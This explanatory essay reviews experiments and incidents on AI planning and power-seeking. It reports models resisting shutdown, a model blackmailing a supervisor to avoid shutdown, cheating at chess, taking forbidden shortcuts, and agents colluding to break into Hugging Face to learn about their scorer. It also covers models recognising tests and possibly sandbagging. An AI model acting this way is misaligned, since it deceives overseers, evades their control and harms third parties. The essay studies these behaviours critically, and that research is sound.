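In the best-known experiments on shutdown, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a list of maths problems, and the models had to run a command to get each new problem. Partway through, a message warned that running the command again would shut the model down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

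Thorstad doesn't find this surprising. The models had instructions to finish the problems and no reason to think that shutdown would do anything except interrupt their work. When the prompt told them to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was 67% when the prompt added that models should comply even if shutdown interrupted their work, and 2% when it said that the shutdown instruction took priority over all others.

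Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then clarified the request further for three leading models. When they explained that the way to shut down was to keep asking for the next problem, the resistance disappeared completely. It also disappeared when they explained that the models were being shut down to be wiped and replaced by a more capable system.

A model with a long-term goal that depended on its survival should have resisted more when it learned that it would be wiped, unless it was hiding its preference. These results therefore count against long-term self-preservation, but they don't rule out that the models avoided shutdown as a means of finishing their task. The instrumental argument predicts that a model that treats "finish the problems" as its main instruction will disable a script that would stop it from finishing. A clearer prompt may reduce shutdown avoidance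 by changing the model's objective, in which case obedience and planning would both be part of the explanation.

A better test of whether models resist shutdown only to finish the problems would be to give the warning after the last one. A model with only that motive should then let the script run. Thorstad also cautions against drawing broad conclusions from one task in which resistance did no serious harm, especially since most of the persistent resistance came from one of the thirteen models.

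### Blackmail in a fictional company

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues, working with Anthropic, placed models in fictional companies where harmful actions would help the models. In the most famous scenario, Claude 4 read emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

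This looks like a plan, because the model combined two facts to gain influence over someone who could switch it off. However, the experimenters' scenario also combined a secret, a threat and a deadline, as thrillers often do, and a model trained on many thrillers might continue the story in the usual way.

*Narration-of-Thought* (2026), a small replication, had a different result. It tested four models on the blackmail scenario and a corporate espionage scenario. Each model ran each scenario three times with ordinary written reasoning and three times with a special form of it, for 48 runs in all. The models clearly refused to commit espionage. In the blackmail scenario, some answers reached their length limit before they finished, but the model was already refusing in each of these.

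The original finding may still be right. The replication used different models, which may have learned from the published scenarios or from later safety training. *Narration-of-Thought* itself concludes that a real test needs harder, less widely known scenarios.

### The comparison with ape language

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI "scheming" (covertly pursuing misaligned goals) with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Researchers thought apes were close to mastering language. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded all the interactions between his chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the right signs. Nim's longest "sentence", of 16 signs, mostly repeated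 a request for an orange.

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute think scheming research has similar faults. They argue that it relies too much on striking anecdotes and too little on control conditions, and that it describes models in terms of beliefs and desires without a clear theory of what would count as evidence. They point out that the blackmail scenario put the model under strong pressure and ruled out other ways to reach its goal.

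They also argue that a menacing story can make an ordinary result look sinister. Suppose researchers tell a model to recommend one dessert but also tell it that another is better. Nobody would be alarmed if it sometimes recommended one and sometimes the other. Many shutdown experiments involve the same kind of conflict between instructions, so the dessert task would make a good control. If models ignored a request to stop recommending a dessert as often as they ignored a request to shut down, they would have no special tendency to resist shutdown.

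They also compare the model to an actor, who may play a gangster convincingly without being one. But in a scaffolded agent, a program carries out the model's commands on a real computer, so a model that is only playing a gangster can still do real damage. The comparison still matters for predicting the model's behavior, because a model that is only playing a part should stop when nothing in the situation suggests that part.

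Some of the evidence survives their criticism. In a study of models playing chess against Stockfish, the researchers counted unexpected moves as possible attempts to cheat, though they could have been bad moves. But Summerfield and colleagues accept that o3 did cheat, since it tried to rewrite the board position in 74% of games. Models in that study were especially likely to cheat when the researchers told them they could not win by normal play, as we would expect if cheating was a means of winning. Summerfield and colleagues want better experiments, and don't claim that scheming is unlikely in future systems. Two benchmarks from 2026 have many of the controls they ask for.

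### When the approved route is blocked

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested whether agents take shortcuts because the shortcuts are useful. Its seven tasks resemble ordinary office work on a computer. In one, a cloud service is about to run short of credits. The agent can reduce what the service uses or ask for more time, but it also has a tool that moves credits from another team. Such transfers require approval from the finance department. In other tasks, the shortcut is to override shutdown controls or use someone else's account.

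Ten models attempted each task three times in each of eight versions, for a total of 1,680 runs. A program checked what the agent did, so the scores didn't depend on how the agent described its reasons. Agents took the shortcut in 5.1% of runs, but the rate varied greatly between versions.

| Version of the task | Runs in which the agent took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut useful but forbidden, approved route open | 1.9% |
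| The same, with the stakes described as critical | 1.9% |
| Shortcut useful but forbidden, approved route blocked | 17.6% |
| Shortcut useful and permitted | 8.1% |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 0.5% |

The last two rows are the best evidence in this group of experiments that agents seek such things as a means to an end. The agents had the same permission in both, but they almost stopped taking the shortcut when it no longer helped. They were also much more likely to break the rules when they couldn't finish the task any other way. Making the stakes sound more dramatic had no effect, which counts against the idea that they were acting out a story about an emergency.

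Obedience explains part of the result, because an agent may take a forbidden shortcut in order to follow its instruction to complete the task. In a follow-up with two Gemini models, the agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the approved route was blocked. Reminding them of the policy reduced this to 4 of 18, as did giving them an approved way to report that they were stuck.

It is harder to rule out a habit of trying whatever tool looks likely to finish the job. In 83 of the 86 cases, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues confirmed from the records that the agent was taking a shortcut to complete its task. In 74 of these, it had tried the approved route first. This could be planning one step ahead or persistence that reinforcement learning has rewarded. The researchers found no evidence of coherent long-term planning against users.

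The shortcuts were also modest forms of power, and some were hardly power. In one task, the agent could leave hidden notes for its future sessions, which is closer to planning across tasks. That task and three others together produced only 13 of the 86 cases.

### System administrators under threat

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) gave seven models control of a Linux computer and ten maintenance jobs to do in a row. Some runs included a warning that the model would be terminated if it passed the tests on fewer than 70% of its jobs. Across 2,800 jobs, another language model flagged 51 cases of possible power-seeking, and human reviewers agreed with 40 of them, or 1.4% of all jobs.

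The threat of termination didn't increase power-seeking. The judging model flagged 14 jobs (2%) with no threat and 7 (1%) with the threat alone. With so few cases, the drop may be due to chance, but models that were quick to protect themselves should have produced a clear rise. To check that the judge could detect power-seeking, Azarm and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Pro outright to acquire more privileges. The judge flagged all 40 runs, which shows that it catches blatant cases. It may have missed subtle ones, because people reviewed only a sample of the jobs it passed as harmless.

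Claude Opus 4.6 did respond to the threat. When its pass rate was 69%, it went back to repair earlier jobs and wrote that it wanted to get above 70%. It was acting to stay in operation, or at least to meet the target, but it did so by doing its assigned work better. It never gave itself extra privileges or hid what it was doing.

Other cases had little to do with power. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, 5.6% after correction, partly because it treated the list of upcoming jobs as permission to start on them. Azarm and colleagues attribute much of this to *hallucination*, meaning the model invented instructions.

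Azarm and colleagues also sent the models a genuine security alert that told them to abandon their work. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected it 60% to 70% of the time and GPT-5.2 about 40% of the time, even though the alert contained the right code. Opus's stated reason was that someone must have stolen the code and was trying to trick it. Developers train models to distrust suspicious messages, and this training explains the refusals at least as well as resistance to shutdown does. The researchers did not count the refusals as power-seeking.

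### Do better planners seek more power?

Yufei He and colleagues (2025) built the InstrumentalEval tests to find out whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Even a clear difference between models trained in different ways would be hard to attribute to planning, because reinforcement learning can improve planning but can also teach persistence and a habit of exploiting whatever gives a high score. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues write that tests of this kind often cover a single type of behaviour or put the model under unusual pressure.

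The other experiments don't show power-seeking rising steadily with planning ability. The three most capable models resisted shutdown most in Schlatter and colleagues' maths task. But in *Instrumental Choices*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took a shortcut. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rivalled classical planners in Corrêa and colleagues' tests, took one in 16.7% of runs, and Google's lighter Gemini 3 Flash took one in 17.3%. No other model exceeded 6.5%. The developer's training seems to matter more here than how well the model plans.

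Persistence may also contribute to power-seeking. In *SysAdmin*, the judge flagged 8.7% of jobs that took 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1% of those that took five or fewer. A stuck agent has more reason to look for extra access, but it also has more turns in which to make a mistake. Grok 4 Fast gave up on hard jobs after four or five turns and had no confirmed cases of power-seeking, though it never completed more than 43% of its jobs.

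A more informative test would give one model different amounts of written reasoning and check whether it takes more shortcuts when it reasons more. If planning causes the shortcuts, extra reasoning should make useful shortcuts more common while useless ones stay rare. The test could still show no effect if the model's objectives include following the rules, because better planning would then help it find honest solutions.

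### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were being tested broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The break-in was far more than a small shortcut, and nobody had written a scenario to tempt the agents into it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what METR found in the agents' messages and written reasoning.

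The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each had to extract secret data from a program by using one particular weakness, and the test's creators estimate that this was impossible for 30% to 40% of the programs. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages, and around 700 of them joined the attack.

Many of the agents could already work out the secret data without using the weakness, but they believed that the scorer would read the record of their work and reject an answer obtained in the wrong way. They hoped to find information at Hugging Face about how the scorer worked. Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 expressed interest in the scorer. It was the main motive for about 60, while another 30 or so mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts.

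OpenAI's scorer didn't actually check how agents got their answers, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone. Their behaviour fits how they believed the scorer worked much better than how it really worked. This is good evidence that they sought access as a means, because a planner acts on its beliefs even when they are wrong.

Some agents also compared outcomes explicitly. One had prepared a risky way to get past the scorer and learn about it, but abandoned it after estimating that it would help in less than 5% of cases and might carry a risk of more than 20%. Another, which coordinated many of the others, pursued the possibility that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the programs it had to beat. It seemed to stop pursuing this when its helpers found no connection, as we would expect if access no longer served its objective. But its record ends soon afterwards, so it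 may have run out of time.

Other agents had much vaguer aims. Wijk and colleagues say that agents often joined the attack without a definite idea of how it would help, hoping to find something useful. Two thirds of the 100 showed a broader interest in credentials or shared infrastructure. A planner might collect these because they help with many things, but an agent that habitually collects any access it can get would do the same.

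The agents were apparently pursuing passing scores, often for other agents as well as themselves. They shared discoveries that no longer helped them, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. One agent passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, so the work continued beyond a single run. The message board gave the agents the shared memory that their scaffolds lacked. This behavior could make a group of agents harder to stop, though it doesn't look like self-preservation for its own sake.

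The original prompt required agents to use only the specified weakness, so obedience to it cannot explain the attack. Agents often wrote that their actions were out of scope, but continued. But they did follow each other. A quarter of the 100 mentioned a direct assignment from another agent or a division of labour, and a researcher told the investigators that the agents' training had included collaboration. Some of the excited talk about a "collective" may come from fiction, but that doesn't explain why they chose a target that might hold information about their scorer.

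Habits from training are the most serious rival explanation. OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and reinforcement learning may have taught them to pursue a passing score by any available means. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose. The agents could have acquired their objective and habit of cooperating in training, then identified Hugging Face through planning as a way to achieve that objective. A reader of one investigator's Planned Obsolescence post about the incident suggests that the agents were simply trying very hard to complete their task, and that hiding information or influencing the evaluator became useful for doing so. The reader offers this as a simpler explanation, but it is essentially the instrumental one.

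The figures on motives are uncertain because GPT-5.6 Sol produced them by classifying the agents' written reasoning, and Wijk and colleagues had no time to check the classifications carefully. About 5% of the agents involved also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Written reasoning can also leave out what caused an action.

Researchers could test the motive in a sealed environment by giving new agents the same impossible tasks and telling half of them, truthfully, that the scorer checks only the final answer. If the agents in July wanted access because of what they believed about the scorer, the informed half should submit the answer without seeking access. If they had a general habit of collecting access, both halves should seek it.

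## Which tests of planning can be relied on?

An experiment in a sealed environment could show why the agents that attacked Hugging Face sought access, provided they behaved there as they would elsewhere. If they recognised that they were being tested, we might learn little from their behaviour and would want to examine their internal states too. Behavioural and mechanistic tests have different weaknesses, which are easiest to see where researchers have used both on the same agent.

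### One agent, tested both ways

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave the model a text map of a square grid, 7 to 15 squares wide, that showed the walls, the model's position and a goal. The model reasoned in writing, chose one step and received an updated map. The researchers checked whether each step lay on a shortest route to the goal.

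The model's accuracy fell as the task became harder, from 97.3% of steps in the smallest grids to 78.7% in the largest. It was 100% in grids without inner walls and 66.6% in the most maze-like ones. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference, so the model probably wasn't relying on memorised layouts or a preference for certain directions. But a simple rule such as "step towards the goal unless a wall is in the way" would produce much the same results. It would be perfect in open grids, get worse with more walls, and work equally well in a rotated grid.

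In another set of grids, the model had to fetch a key to get through a locked door. It succeeded in every run, which the simple rule could not do, although the prompt explained that the door would not open without the key. The researchers then removed the door, so the key was useless. The model still collected it in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong steps were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

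They also trained probes on the model's internal states just before it began reasoning and just after it finished. Before reasoning, the probe correctly identified the contents of a given square about 75% of the time. It placed the agent and the goal less than two squares from their true positions on average, but often missed walls. After reasoning, accuracy fell to 60%.

Another probe tried to predict the model's next ten moves all at once. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. It was better at getting all of the first five moves right before reasoning, when it did so 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. Arghal and colleagues think reasoning shifts the model from a broad picture of the grid towards its next step. The model may also no longer need to keep that picture in the states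 they probed, because it can look back at what it has written.

Random guessing is a weak baseline for these probes because the moves on a route often repeat, and a probe that detected only the rough direction of the goal could predict several correctly. Larger probes did not consistently do better, which suggests that the probes themselves weren't solving the mazes. However, the model got a new map before every step, so it may have computed the later moves only when it reached them.

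### What one method would have missed

Behavioural tests alone can't show whether the model took a wrong step because it misunderstood the grid or because it failed to pursue the goal. Arghal and colleagues therefore compared the model's steps with the map of the grid they had decoded from its internal states. On average, 57.9% of its wrong steps would have been right if the decoded map had been accurate, which suggests that many of the errors came from a faulty picture of the grid.

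That figure needs a control, because any slightly wrong map will make some wrong steps look right. The researchers could move the agent and the goal on the real map by random amounts, as large as the probe's typical errors, and count how many of the model's mistakes the altered maps explain. Overall, the real map predicted the model's steps better (86.9%) than the decoded map (82.5%).

Probes alone would not have revealed the attraction to useless keys, because the researchers had trained the map probes to identify only walls, open squares, the agent and the goal. Nor would they have revealed how the models behaved when most of the grid was hidden until the agent came near. In those grids, GPT-OSS-20B and OpenAI's more capable GPT-5.1 both walked into known dead ends and retraced their steps. Their written reasoning was almost entirely about the next step. Arghal and colleagues left these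 grids out of the main study because they couldn't distinguish a lack of ability from a lack of goal-directedness.

The behaviour and the probes don't show whether the model *uses* the map and moves that the probes found. To test this, the researchers swapped internal states between pairs of grids that called for different steps. They made 456 swaps in single layers, and none changed the model's choice. Swapping all the layers at once did change it, but only at the text of the map or just before the answer. The first swap more or less gives the model the other map, and the second gives it the other answer. The study therefore provides evidence that the model's internal states contained the information, but doesn't establish that this information guided the agent.

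### The two kinds of test compared

| | Behavioural tests | Mechanistic tests |
|---|---|---|
| What they measure | Whether actions change with the goal and surroundings as a planner's would | Whether internal states contain a map, future actions or predicted outcomes, and whether actions depend on them |
| What makes a non-planner pass | General rules, remembered solutions, frequent feedback | Probes that solve the task themselves, information that the system never uses |
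| What makes a planner fail | Missing skills, an outdated model of the world, a wish to look incapable | Plans in an unexpected form, or spread over many layers |
| Access | Permission to run the system | The system's weights and internal states |
| Main costs | Many runs, and situations that training did not cover | New probes or feature networks for each model, and expert analysis |
| Largest systems so far | Leading closed models | For planning, open models of up to 70 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Haiku. For recognition of tests, Anthropic's leading models |
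| Parts of the definition they reach | Execution and pursuit of an objective, with indirect evidence of a world model | World model, plan, and the plan's effect on action, with limited evidence about the objective |

Mechanistic tests have particular trouble identifying objectives, partly because a system may not represent its objective in the terms researchers use. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that finds cheese by looking for something yellow. A probe for "cheese" might find nothing in its brain, but an experimenter could quickly discover what the mouse was following by showing it a yellow block of wood. They also cite a study of real mice whose brain cells tracked their progress through a task, whatever the goal was.

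Behavioural tests are less reliable for identifying the world model and the plan, because the model in the grid experiments could have reached the goal through many combinations of rules and look-ahead.

### When a system recognises a test

A clean record in behavioural tests is weaker evidence if the system can tell that they are tests. Suppose an agent would take a forbidden resource in half of the situations where it would help, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises none of 20 tests, its chance of behaving well in all of them is 0.5<sup>20</sup>, about one in a million. If it recognises each test with probability 0.9, the chance is

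$$(0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.5)^{20} = 0.95^{20} \approx 0.36.$$

A clean record would almost rule out such an agent in the first case, but in the second it would tell us very little.

Current models recognise tests fairly well. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models to tell records of tests from records of real use. Given one record of each kind, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, would rate the test as more test-like about 89% of the time. The weakest models would do so 76% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The newest model from each closed developer did best. Models may recognise fewer tests when nobody asks them to look. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no recognition to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

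The effect of recognising a test on a model's behaviour is less clear. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an OpenAI study that compared how six models behaved in a test about respecting warnings and in similar situations during real coding work. The models wrote that they were being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, depending on the model, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. Yet they behaved worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

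The difference seems to have depended on what the models thought the test was for. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their input. The test situations approximately matched the real ones, rather than exactly, but the result shows that recognizing a test can make a model look less safe as well as safer.

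Other results are mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. Anthropic saw only modest effects in Claude Opus 4.8, but described them as trends worth watching. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment, which its author calls very tentative, that added a line to one task identifying it as part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Cheating by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%, but cheating by its successor, Fable 5.2, fell from 34% to 7%. A planner that expected to be caught would behave like Fable 5.2, and so would a model with a trained habit of being careful whenever a prompt mentions testing.

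Whether a model recognizes a test probably matters less when researchers are testing whether it *can* plan, since it usually has no reason to fail a maze task on purpose. However, Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports Anthropic's warning that a model could deliberately underperform to improve its chances of being deployed or to reduce monitoring. Recognition is the most serious problem for tests of what a system does when it could gain power, because a planner with bad objectives would have the most to hide there.

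### Can internal tests detect recognition?

Examining a model's internal states might reveal that it recognises a test even when it doesn't say so. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that probes of these states could separate test prompts from real ones in six open models of up to 49 billion parameters. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test prompts showed no sign that the model recognised the test, and the probes were little or no better than random directions at predicting which answers would show it. When the researchers shifted the internal states towards the "test" side, the models mentioned being tested more often, so these states can affect what a model writes.

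Measurements of a much larger model also disagree. *Evaluation Awareness* summarises Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, whose internal states suggested it suspected a test in about 29% of the conversations in Anthropic's main behavioural tests. Of the individual turns in these conversations, 6.5% showed recognition only in the internal states, 0.8% only in the text, and 0.3% in both. Each method therefore missed most of what the other found, and we don't know how much both missed.

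Developers can also suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested and see whether its behaviour changes, as Anthropic tried with Claude Opus 4.6. Results quoted in *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the blogger thezvi, show modest increases in some kinds of bad behaviour, such as cooperating with harmful instructions. This could mean that the model behaves worse when it thinks a situation is real. But noticing that a situation looks staged may also help the model spot people trying to misuse it. Suppressing recognition would then remove a safeguard that also works in real use.

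Internal tests can't yet confirm that the most capable models mistook a test for a real situation. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often wrote that it was being tested.

### A procedure in four steps

A combined procedure can cover every part of Carlsmith's definition. Suppose that on Monday a bakery's agent has instructions to get flour by Friday as cheaply as possible. The north mill charges $300 and can deliver on Wednesday. The south mill charges $400, delivers on Thursday, and requires new customers to register before they order. The agent orders from the north mill, as it has done every week.

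1. **Vary the goal and the surroundings.** The testers ask for organic flour, which only the south mill sells. Separately, they close the north road until Saturday. A planner should register with the south mill and order there in both cases. If the north delivery slips only to Thursday, it should still order from the north mill, because the flour will arrive in time.
2. **Locate candidate plans.** Before the agent acts, the testers look in its written reasoning and internal states for the mill it will choose and the day it expects delivery. The prompt should give only the departure day and the travel time, so that a probe can't just read the delivery day from the prompt. The probes also need controls, such as random labels.
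3. **Intervene on them.** The testers change the internal state that represents the north mill's delivery day from Wednesday to Saturday and leave the prompt alone. A planner should now register with the south mill and then order from it. Changing the day to Thursday should make no difference, and neither should a random change of similar size.
4. **Predict behaviour in a new situation.** Both mills are late, but another branch of the bakery has spare flour, and the agent would have to book a van to collect it. The testers write down what they expect a planner to do before they run the agent.

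| Step | Evidence for planning | Evidence against planning |
|---|---|---|
| Vary | The agent switches mills only when the change matters | It always orders from the north mill, or switches after any change |
| Locate | Probes find the expected delivery day before the agent acts, and the controls fail | Thorough searches find only a record of which mill it usually uses |
| Intervene | Changing the day to Saturday makes it register and then order from the south mill | Changing the day has no effect, while changing the record of its usual mill does |
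| Predict | It books the van and collects the flour | It orders from a late mill or does nothing |

The last step should include many new situations and at least one rival explanation. Suppose the testers try ten, each with two options. The planning account gives the option it favours a probability of 0.8, while a rival account treats the two as equally likely. If the agent takes the planner's option *k* times, the evidence favours planning by a factor of

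$$\frac{0.8^k \times 0.2^{10-k}}{0.5^{10}}.$$

This ratio is about 110 if all ten choices match and about 7 if eight do. If only five match, the evidence favours the rival account by about 9 to 1. The calculation assumes that the situations are independent, so ten versions of the same late delivery would be much weaker evidence.

The steps may give conflicting results. If the agent passes the first and last but the testers find nothing inside it, they can still treat it as a planner in situations like the ones they tried, though with less confidence in situations that differ more. If the intervention works but the agent fails in the new situations, it probably plans with a model that doesn't cover those situations.

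The testers should also check whether the agent recognises the test, by telling it in half of the runs that it is being tested and by comparing its choices with records of real orders. A clear pass would show only that the agent makes plans about flour. To learn whether it would seek power, the testers would have to give it an opportunity to do so, such as access to another branch's bank account in a sealed copy of the company's systems. If the agent recognised the test, that would undermine this result more than the result about flour.

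### Could a developer or a regulator use it now?

Researchers have carried out most of this procedure on the small network that plays Sokoban. Developers could do the first and last steps with any agent today, and OpenAI's study shows that developers can compare the results with real use.

The middle steps are much harder in a large model. Anthropic's work on Claude Opus 4.6 shows that a developer can change internal states in a leading system, but nobody has shown how to find a plan that covers many actions in such a system. Changing single layers of GPT-OSS-20B had no effect even in a grid seven squares wide. At present, a failure to find a plan in a frontier model would probably reflect the limits of the method more than the absence of a plan.

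A regulator that can only send prompts to a closed model can carry out only the first and last steps and read whatever reasoning the developer shares. For the other two steps, it would need access to the weights, or the developer would have to run the tests while the regulator watched. Li and colleagues, who include researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, designed their measure of recognition to work without such access. They recommend reporting it alongside safety test results, and a regulator could ask developers to do this now.
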